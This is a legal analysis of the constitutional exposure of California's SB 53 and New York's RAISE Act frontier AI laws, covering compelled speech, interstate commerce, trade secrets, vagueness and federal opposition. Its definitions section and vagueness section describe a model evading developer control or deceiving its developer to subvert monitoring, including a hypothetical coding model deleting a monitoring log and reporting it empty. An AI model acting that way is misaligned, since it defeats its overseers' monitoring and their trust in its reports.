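# Which duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are most open to constitutional challenge

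## What the two laws require and what a challenge would have to show

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence models. Companies that train such models must publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, release information about each new model, and report serious incidents to the state. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its duties on developers have applied since January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

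Most of these duties require a company to write something and give it to the public or to an official. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A duty is "exposed" to the extent that a court is likely to block it, which is separate from a company's risk of being fined for violating it. Even a duty that every company meets easily can be unconstitutional if it makes them voice opinions they don't hold. Both laws have severability clauses, which are meant to let a court strike down one duty and leave the rest in force, so each duty needs its own assessment.

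No suit against either law was known as of early December 2026. In November, LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported on a separate frontier AI lawsuit, in which online safety and consumer groups are suing five AI companies to halt further development.

### Who the laws cover

The two statutes share most of their definitions nearly word for word. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the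 previous calendar year.

The law firm DWT points out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, license or build on someone else's model. California's definition of a frontier developer also excludes them. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and universities. SB 53 has no such exemption.

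Much of what developers must write concerns "catastrophic risk," which is a narrow term in both statutes. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of the following:

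- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form and risks from lawful federal activity. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. The definition matters for the speech question because developers have to describe their models' dangers using a category that legislators drew up, and some may think it is the wrong one.

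### The duties

California section numbers below refer to the Business and Professions Code unless the Labor Code is cited. New York section numbers refer to the General Business Law.

| Duty and section | Who must do it | What it must contain | Who reads it | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Safety framework**<br>CA § 22757.12(a)–(b)<br>NY § 1421(1)–(2) | Large frontier developers | How the company handles ten listed topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, outside evaluators, security and internal use | The public | Keep posted; review yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | CA: $1 million per violation<br>NY: $1 million, then $3 million |
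| **Transparency report**<br>CA § 22757.12(c)(1)<br>NY § 1421(3)(a) | All frontier developers | Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | The public | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Same amounts, for large developers only |
| **Public risk-assessment summary**<br>CA § 22757.12(c)(2)<br>NY § 1421(3)(b) | Large frontier developers | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps under the framework | The public | With the transparency report | CA: $1 million per violation<br>NY: $1 million, then $3 million |
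| **Summary filed with the state**<br>CA § 22757.12(d)<br>NY § 1422(2) | Large frontier developers | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | CA: Office of Emergency Services<br>NY: office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | CA: $1 million per violation<br>NY: $1 million, then $3 million |
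| **Incident report**<br>CA § 22757.13(c)<br>NY § 1422(3) | All frontier developers | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, any link to internal use | The same two offices | CA: 15 days<br>NY: 72 hours<br>Both: 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Same amounts, for large developers only |
| **Whistleblower protection**<br>CA Labor Code § 1107.1<br>NY: none | All frontier developers; anonymous channel for large ones only | No gag rules or retaliation; notice of rights; an internal reporting process | Covered employees read the notice; their reports go to managers or officials | Post notice at all times or send it yearly; update anonymous reporters monthly | No set fine; employees can sue and recover attorney's fees |
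| **Disclosure statement**<br>CA: none<br>NY § 1428 | Large frontier developers | Business names, addresses, major owners, points of contact | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Before operating in New York; renew at least every two years | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs |

A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and must also "implement" and "comply with" it. Neither statute sets a minimum level of safety or fixes the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The company chooses its own rules, but breaking them is a violation that can bring a fine. Publishing the framework is speech, while obeying its safety procedures looks much more like conduct, which states regulate routinely.

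For most developers, the transparency report is a short list of product facts, but large developers must also include the risk summaries. A company can put all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document that AI companies commonly publish with a model. It can redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

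Besides requiring developers to speak, both states ban certain statements, in section 22757.12(e) in California and section 1421(4) in New York. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

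The documents that go to the state are mostly hidden from the public, because public-records laws in both states exempt incident reports and the summaries about a company's internal use of its own models. (New York's exemption cites section 1421 for those summaries, but the duty to file them is in section 1422, which looks like a drafting error.) Officials can share incident reports with other parts of government, and they must produce annual reports with anonymized totals from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

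A "critical safety incident" is one of four things. Three of them involve actual harm:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or tampering with them or stealing them, where death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

The remaining kind of incident does not require that anyone be harmed. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deciding whether this has happened takes much more judgment than determining whether someone has died.

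In both states, if a federal law, regulation or guidance document sets incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, the state office may designate it, and a developer can then follow the federal standard instead. New York would still require copies of the reports.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who sues has to show that protected activity, such as a report to the Attorney General, contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

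For everything else in SB 53, only the state Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, and the amount depends on how severe the violation was. New York's Attorney General brings civil actions under the RAISE Act, which creates no right for private parties to sue. Under both laws, smaller frontier developers must provide transparency reports and incident reports, but the $1 million and $3 million penalties apply only to large developers. That could affect who can bring a challenge.

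### Where New York differs

The laws differ most visibly in their reporting deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Under New York's law, a developer may therefore have to report an incident it only suspects.

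A challenger would probably also notice a small difference in wording. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" the ten topics. New York's codified text, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires one that "describes in detail" how the company "handles" them. New York's version appears to call for more, and more specific, speech about the same topics. The states also differ on the quarterly summaries. A developer in California can choose a different reasonable schedule and notify the state, but in New York the office has to agree to the change.

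New York has a dedicated office, DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, while California gave the job to its existing emergency services agency. DIGIT made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch." DIGIT opened registration for large frontier developers on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

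To register, a developer files the disclosure statement set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A privately held company must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, plus anyone who did in the previous five years. A public company names only holders of 50 percent or more. These disclosures are mundane, but on paper a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. No other filing in either law is a condition of doing business in the state.

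New York's duties can also grow, because Section 1429 lets the office write rules. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as disclosing what happened after an incident. DWT notes that California's agency has no comparable general power. A ruling on the RAISE Act as it stands in January 2027 might not settle whether duties the office adds later are constitutional.

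The RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers, though published summaries conflict on this point. Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, an overview from the law firm Jones Walker, lists a ban on retaliating against employees who disclose dangers. The law's full text contains no such protection, and none of the ten sections officially listed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) concerns employees. Loring wrote on January 2, 2026, before the legislature had taken up the amendment, and combined the amendment's expected terms with duties from the older text.

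People still confuse the current RAISE Act with the original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* says the original covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, and required a yearly independent audit. According to Loring, it also barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm" and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul objected that the bill put broad obligations on developers without enough specificity, and she signed it on December 19, 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in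 early January and cleared its second chamber on March 11, and that Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the entire original article and replaced it with one modeled closely on SB 53. It removed the audit, the deployment ban and the larger fines, so criticism of those provisions doesn't apply to the current law.

### Compelled speech and the three tests

Compelled speech is speech that the government requires a person or company to make. The classic example is a state ordering schoolchildren to salute the flag, a requirement the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1943. NetChoice, a tech trade group, now wants a federal court to strike down a California law that will require social media platforms to display mental health warnings. It argues that the state cannot force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt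 Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

But governments lawfully compel a great deal of speech. Food companies list their ingredients, and lenders state their interest rates. Part of the reason is that the First Amendment protects commercial speech less strongly than other kinds. The core of commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, such as a supermarket flyer giving the price of eggs. A letter from the supermarket's owner to a newspaper about farm policy is fully protected, even though a business is behind it. Many statements that companies make about themselves fall in a gray area between these two, including most of the documents required under SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

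Judges have three main tests for laws like these, and the tests differ in how much the state has to prove.

**Strict scrutiny** is the hardest test to pass, and most laws that face it fail. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no option that burdens speech less would work. Suppose a city made every bookstore hang a sign urging customers to support a school-funding measure. The law would fail because the city could put up its own signs instead.

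**Intermediate scrutiny** comes from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. A state may restrict truthful commercial speech about a lawful product only if it has a substantial interest and the law directly advances that interest and goes no further than necessary. A city that banned liquor billboards near schools would need some evidence that the billboards encourage children to drink, and some reason for the size of the zone. Courts have upheld some restrictions under this test and struck down others.

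***Zauderer* review** is the most lenient. In 1985 the Court held that Ohio could require a lawyer who advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees to add that they might still owe court costs. Under this test, a compelled commercial disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, and not unduly burdensome. Calorie counts on restaurant menus are a familiar example.

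The choice among these tests could easily decide a case. A duty to publish a summary of catastrophic risks might survive if a judge treats it like a calorie-labeling rule, but it would probably fail under strict scrutiny.

### Getting an early order

A constitutional case can take years, so a company that objects to a duty will probably ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case proceeds. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter*, the challenger must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts generally treat the last two requirements as a single question when the opponent is the government.

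In speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to matter most. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable harm, so a company that shows a probable violation has usually shown most of what it needs to prove irreparable harm too. Once the company makes a credible case that a law burdens its speech, the state has to justify the law under whichever test applies.

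The required showing depends partly on the state. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sometimes accepts "serious questions" about a law's validity instead of a showing that the challenger is likely to win, if the hardships tip sharply in the challenger's favor. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, generally does not allow that weaker showing against a state that is carrying out a statute in the public interest. Delay is a bigger obstacle in California, however, because developers have been subject to SB 53 for eleven months, and a long wait before suing makes it harder to claim that harm is urgent. A company challenging the RAISE Act before January 1, 2027 would not have that problem.

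The scope of a challenge affects how hard it is to win and whom it protects. A company can attack a duty in all its applications, but under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) it must then show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. That is difficult when a single duty covers both a model's release date and the company's views on bioweapons risk. It is easier to attack only what the state demands of one company, but the resulting order would normally protect only that company. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), even a successful challenge to every application should generally bring relief only to the parties that sued.

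## Who could sue, and on what grounds besides free speech

A court order against either law would normally protect only the parties to the case, so it matters who sues. Apart from the federal government, the realistic plaintiffs are companies that train frontier models and their trade groups. To get into court, a plaintiff has to show that a particular duty injures it or soon will.

### Developers and trade groups

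The developer with the clearest record of suing states over AI laws is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is challenging a California law on disclosing training data in *xAI v. Bonta*, and on April 9, 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). HR Dive describes xAI as a subsidiary of SpaceX, and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act count affiliates' revenue, so xAI would be a large frontier developer even if its own sales were modest. A suit is not certain, though, because in 2024 Musk publicly backed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill that Newsom vetoed.

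Anthropic is an unlikely plaintiff. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, both Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favor of it, while asking for a national law. An endorsement doesn't waive anyone's rights, but a company that has praised a duty would look odd if it told a judge that the duty injures it. The major developers had also voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before either law existed. The California Legislature noted this in its findings, and added that some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

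Companies can sue through a trade group without putting their own names on the complaint. NetChoice is the obvious candidate, because it often sues states over internet laws and its members include Meta and Google, which both train large AI models. On June 17, 2025, it asked Hochul to veto the original RAISE bill, arguing in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025) that a patchwork of state rules would be unworkable for a technology that crosses borders. It also objected that the bill blamed developers for other people's misuse, and that phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and "reasonable protections" were too vague to follow.

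NetChoice's free-speech objection relied on *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit held that California compelled speech when it required businesses to give opinions about their websites' potential harms. Hedger saw the same problem in making AI companies describe how they reduce the risk of "critical harm." The 2026 amendment removed the vague phrases and the duty to prevent unreasonable risk, but companies must still publish an account of how they manage risk. The free-speech objection can still be raised against that requirement.

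SB 53 also had industry opponents. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the trade group TechNet among those opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not yet have considered the previous week's changes.

A trade group can sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone, the case fits the group's purpose, and the claim doesn't require individual members to take part. The last condition encourages trade groups to challenge a whole law, because a claim about what one company must disclose depends on that company's evidence. Having a member that the law covers also matters. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the American Innovators Network, a startup advocacy group, have published detailed constitutional arguments against state AI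 laws, but neither trains frontier models.

A state could argue that frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less have no injury to sue over, because the main civil penalties don't apply to them. Such a company might answer that both statutes leave other legal remedies in place, and that California's attorney general could still use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices generally. That answer is plausible, but a large developer wouldn't need it because the main penalties do apply to large developers.

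### Suing before the state enforces anything

Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), a company can challenge a law before breaking it if it intends to do something that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and if it faces a credible threat of enforcement. To challenge a duty to publish, the company would need to say what it would leave out or write differently if it had the choice. A developer that would publish the same document anyway has a weaker case.

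SB 53 already binds developers, so a suit against it would not be too early. The RAISE Act binds nobody until January 1, 2027, and whether a suit could proceed before then would depend on how real the threat of enforcement is. In February 2025, for example, a federal judge found that claims against California's SB 253, which requires companies to report greenhouse gas emissions, had come too soon. Mondaq's *Federal Judge Dismisses Constitutional Claims* explains that the state agency had not yet published the regulations that would impose the duty, and that the plaintiffs had not identified a threat of enforcement.

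A challenger to the RAISE Act would be better placed to sue. The statute spells out most of the duties, DIGIT is already registering developers, and the attorney general has set up an enforcement unit. Courts in the Second Circuit tend to presume that a state will enforce a new law unless officials say otherwise. A large developer could therefore probably sue in December 2026. But a suit over the extra reporting or publication requirements that section 1429 allows would be premature until DIGIT wrote them.

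An early suit can also lead to an agreement to pause enforcement. xAI sued Colorado almost three months before that state's law was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. HR Dive reports that the court then granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, and that xAI was to seek an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of the state adopting new rules or a new law. A similar agreement in New York would give a developer some relief and leave the constitutional question open.

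### Attacking a whole law

NetChoice ran into trouble in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* by challenging Florida's and Texas's social media laws in their entirety. The lower courts had mostly considered Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, and the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back because nobody had worked out what the laws meant for services such as direct messages, email and online marketplaces. A company can avoid that analysis by challenging only what the state requires of it. Challenging a whole law is even harder outside the First Amendment, where the challenger must show that the law has no valid applications or lacks a "plainly legitimate sweep." SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover few companies and list the documents they require, so analyzing all their applications would at least take less work than in *Moody*.

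### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have long held that this power also limits state laws when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for the American Innovators Network, explains how the doctrine might apply to AI. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders, and its power to regulate conduct in other states is limited. Under the *Pike* test, named after a 1970 case, a law's burden on interstate commerce also must not clearly exceed its local benefits.

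*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), an essay for a16z, applies this doctrine to the original RAISE bill. Its main point is that developers can't avoid the law by staying out of New York. The law could reach a company that trains its model in another state and never deals with a New York customer, if someone else uses the model to offer a service there. Prohibiting use in New York wouldn't help much, because users can easily get around the restriction, and a developer that releases a model openly can't control where people run it.

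They also argue that a company can't limit its costs by writing a safety policy for one state, and that it can't raise the price of a free product. They see little benefit to weigh against those costs, because they doubt that procedural requirements make anyone safer. They warn that studying catastrophic harms could distract a small company from more routine safety problems.

The 2026 amendment weakened this argument considerably. Perault and Ramaswamy worried most about startups, but the heaviest duties now fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They also feared that a lawsuit could keep an open model from the public, but the amended Act does not ban releases. Their criticism of how far the Act reaches beyond New York still applies.

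The Supreme Court answered much of the rest in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in confined stalls, and producers in other states sued. The producers said compliance would raise production costs by 9.2 percent and cost the industry $290 million to $348 million. The Court held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that farmers could convert all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there.

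The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* notes that the ruling was fractured. Only four justices joined the part of the opinion that found the burden too small, although both the memo and the a16z essay say a majority did. Four dissenters thought the producers had alleged enough to continue with their *Pike* claim. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the dissenters about the size of the burden, but thought judges had no way to weigh it against California's moral interest in how pigs live. She might see an AI case differently, because preventing mass deaths is a more familiar kind of benefit.

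The *Pike* test therefore survives, though Arnold & Porter concedes that challengers rarely won under it even before 2023. The firm says the better targets now include laws that a company can't avoid by leaving the state or splitting its operations. The AI laws fit that description fairly well, but they impose a much smaller burden than rebuilding barns. A large developer can post one safety framework on one website, and the two statutes are so similar that much the same document should satisfy both.

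xAI alleged a heavier burden in its Colorado suit. It argued that it might have to retrain its models nationwide, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires retraining unless a company's own framework calls for it.

The limit on regulating conduct outside the state might matter more for SB 53 than for the RAISE Act, because SB 53 has no clause confining it to models with a connection to California. The duty to submit quarterly summaries looks most exposed to this challenge, since the summaries can concern a model that a company uses only internally, in another state. A judge would probably read the statute narrowly rather than strike it down, because California courts presume that state laws don't apply to conduct outside the state. California could also argue that a model that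 escaped its developer's control in Nevada might harm Californians.

This claim would suit a developer based outside the state whose law it challenges. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that xAI stressed to the Colorado court that it had no offices in that state, and that its headquarters are in Palo Alto, California. Having its headquarters in California would weaken the same claim against SB 53.

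A claim that the laws favor in-state organizations would be difficult too. In the climate case, the judge found that SB 261, which requires companies to report climate-related risks, did not discriminate because it covered companies doing business in California wherever they were based, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Chamber of Commerce v. California Air Resources Board*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also treat local and outside companies alike. New York does exempt academic research at accredited colleges in the state but not the same work at colleges elsewhere, such as MIT. A university outside New York could challenge that as plain favoritism, which courts treat harshly, but only if it had trained a frontier model, and a court could fix the problem by extending the exemption.

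A successful Commerce Clause claim could invalidate a whole statute, or block it only for models with little connection to the state. Either result looks unlikely.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without just compensation, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Forcing a company to publish a secret can destroy the secret's value. A federal appeals court relied on that idea in 2002 to strike down a Massachusetts law allowing the state to publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. xAI makes a similar claim about its training data in *xAI v. Bonta*.

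The redaction rights in SB 53 and the RAISE Act answer most of this objection for published documents. If a company's framework described an original method for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, the company could redact the method and describe the redaction only in general terms. A dispute could still arise if the attorney general thought the company had redacted too much.

The redaction rights don't cover incident reports or the internal-use summaries that developers send to the state. But developers write those documents themselves, and the public-records exemptions should keep them from competitors. An apparent citation error in New York's law leaves some doubt about its exemption for the summaries, though the state's public-records law separately protects trade secrets.

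Officials can also share some of these documents. In California, they must "strongly consider" trade-secret risks before sending incident reports to legislators or other agencies. Under the New York State Senate text, the office "may consider" such risks but doesn't have to, and it can also share the internal-use summaries. Sharing a secret within government probably isn't a taking if the recipients keep it confidential.

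New York also gives developers no right to redact their registration statements. DIGIT must publish a list of registered developers, and the statute expressly exempts only their contact details from publication. DIGIT might read that as permission to publish the names of a private company's major investors. Those investors may want privacy, but their names would rarely qualify as trade secrets.

Even a good takings claim usually leads only to compensation. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts generally have no reason to block a government action when the owner can sue for compensation. A developer might win money, or perhaps an order protecting one passage from publication, but the duty to publish would remain in force. A takings claim looks weaker than one based on interstate commerce or vagueness, and it seems unlikely to remove even one duty.

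### Vagueness

Due process requires a law to be clear enough that people can tell what it demands and officials can't enforce it arbitrarily. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in business regulations with civil penalties than in criminal laws, but they are stricter when a law affects speech. A challenger to SB 53 or the RAISE Act would ask for the stricter approach.

xAI has already made a vagueness argument against Colorado. Mealey’s, in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, reports the company's claim that the law failed to define terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" adequately. xAI added that the state's attorney general alone enforces the law, which it said invited arbitrary enforcement. The attorneys general of California and New York also control the main penalties under the frontier AI laws.

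"Catastrophic risk" is less vague than it sounds, because the definition sets numbers for deaths, injuries and property damage and lists what the model must do for a harm to count. Reasonable experts could still disagree about whether a chatbot's advice on growing bacteria is "expert-level," or whether a risk that nobody has seen yet is "foreseeable and material."

That uncertainty does limited harm in a safety framework, because each company sets its own thresholds for when a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The ban on "materially false or misleading" statements uses wording familiar from securities law and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

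The trigger for a new transparency report is less clear. A developer must publish one when it releases a "substantially modified" model, but neither statute defines the phrase. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial, but smaller ones don't have to write frameworks. Developers may also struggle to tell whether the laws cover them. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, the state's statute requires it to consider how well people can determine whether they are covered before they start training.

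The best target for a vagueness claim is the category of critical safety incident that covers deception without injury. For example, a coding model might, during ordinary work, delete a log that its developer uses to monitor it and then report that the log was empty. The developer would have to decide whether the model used "deceptive techniques" to subvert monitoring and whether its behavior showed "materially increased catastrophic risk." Two competent safety teams could disagree, and New York's 72-hour deadline leaves little time to decide. DIGIT could reduce the uncertainty by issuing rules with examples.

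If a court found the term "catastrophic risk" too vague, it could block the safety frameworks, the risk summaries and part of the ban on false statements, because all of them depend on that term. The basic transparency report and New York's registration duty would remain. SB 53's whistleblower rules have their own, nearly identical definition, so they would also be vulnerable. Such a ruling is unlikely because the definition includes numbers and examples. A challenge to the deception clause alone has a better chance of success, though probably still below 50%. If it succeeded, developers would still have to report the incidents that involve actual harm.

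## What the federal Justice Department has done and might do

The president has ordered the federal government to fight state AI laws, and since January 2026 the Justice Department has had an AI Litigation Task Force to do so. The department isn't known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it has taken part in xAI's suits against two other states. Its conduct in those suits suggests that a developer would have to bring the free-speech claim itself, with at most support from federal lawyers.

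### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). In it, he calls for one "minimally burdensome" national standard and tells several agencies to act against state laws until Congress creates it. In a June 22 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the advocacy group TechFreedom, found that of the agencies with deadlines in March or earlier, only the Justice Department had been on time.

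| Who must act | Task | Deadline | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Created it on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and a notice cutting some broadband funding to those states | March 11, 2026 | Had published neither by June 22 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed a statement in July |
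| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | Was still waiting for the list on June 22 |
| White House advisers | Recommend a law that overrides conflicting state AI laws | None | Released a framework in March |

The passage that best fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act is in section 4, which requires the Commerce list to include laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. Both state laws consist mostly of duties to disclose and report. But the passage leaves open which disclosure duties are unconstitutional, and the Commerce Department's opinion on that wouldn't bind a judge.

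The order doesn't suspend any state law, and it couldn't. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, but not a president's instructions to his own officials. An order can therefore displace state law only when the president is using a power that Congress or the Constitution gave him. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas was not bound by President George W. Bush's memorandum telling state courts to carry out an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. Trump's order also directs agencies to act "consistent with applicable law," and it gives private parties no rights they can enforce against the federal government. Developers therefore still have to obey SB 53.

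The funding threat could have some effect even without a court ruling. States on the list would lose access to some of the money in a federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows. California or New York might decide that keeping a particular duty isn't worth losing that money.

### The task force and the missing list

*Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a one-page memo from the Attorney General to Justice Department employees, set up the task force. The Attorney General or a designee chairs it, and the Associate Attorney General is vice chair. The remaining members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the Deputy Attorney General, the Associate Attorney General and the Solicitor General. The Attorney General can add other members.

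Under the memo, the task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy, including on the grounds that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, are preempted (overridden) by existing federal regulations, or are "otherwise unlawful." The memo doesn't mention the First Amendment, but that is weak evidence of the department's plans, because its list of grounds comes from the order and "otherwise unlawful" is broad enough to cover a speech claim.

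In *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, the law firm Baker Botts expected the Commerce Department to identify laws first and then refer them to the task force. It also noted that the order names only Colorado's law. The task force didn't wait for Commerce, and the order doesn't require it to. Section 3 lets the task force challenge the laws Commerce identifies "if appropriate," along with any others.

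AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the Commerce Department's list appeared on March 11 and named SB 53, but this is probably wrong. More than three months after that date, Jung's WLF commentary described the FCC as stuck because the list hadn't appeared. The commentary wasn't fully up to date, since it also described a Colorado bill as awaiting the governor's signature weeks after it had become law, but a list published on March 11 would have been out for months. It is unclear whether Commerce has published a list since June. If one named SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a federal suit would become more likely, but the law would be no weaker in court.

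Some members of Congress wanted the RAISE Act on the list. Their letter to the Commerce Department, posted by Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, objects to the Act's "mandatory annual audits" and "broad liability provisions." Those criticisms fit the original bill, not the amended Act. The letter also objects to the Act's reach beyond New York. That complaint still applies, but the letter presents it as an interstate commerce problem, not a speech problem.

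Most predictions about which state laws the federal government will target have named laws other than SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In March 2026 S&P Global reported one observer's view that Colorado's law and Illinois's biometric privacy law were among the most likely targets. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, a report for the Institute for Family Studies, groups the RAISE Act with Colorado's law as examples of the "woke" state laws that the administration cites, though it's unclear whether officials named the RAISE Act or Hayden supplied the example. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. That fairly describes the administration's attitude, but it doesn't show that the Justice Department, the White House or the FTC has called either law unconstitutional.

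### The Colorado case

The Colorado law that xAI challenged in April 2026, SB24-205, would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. xAI's complaint raised six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Rocky Mountain Voice, a Colorado news site, reports that the department joined xAI's equal-protection claim but not others.

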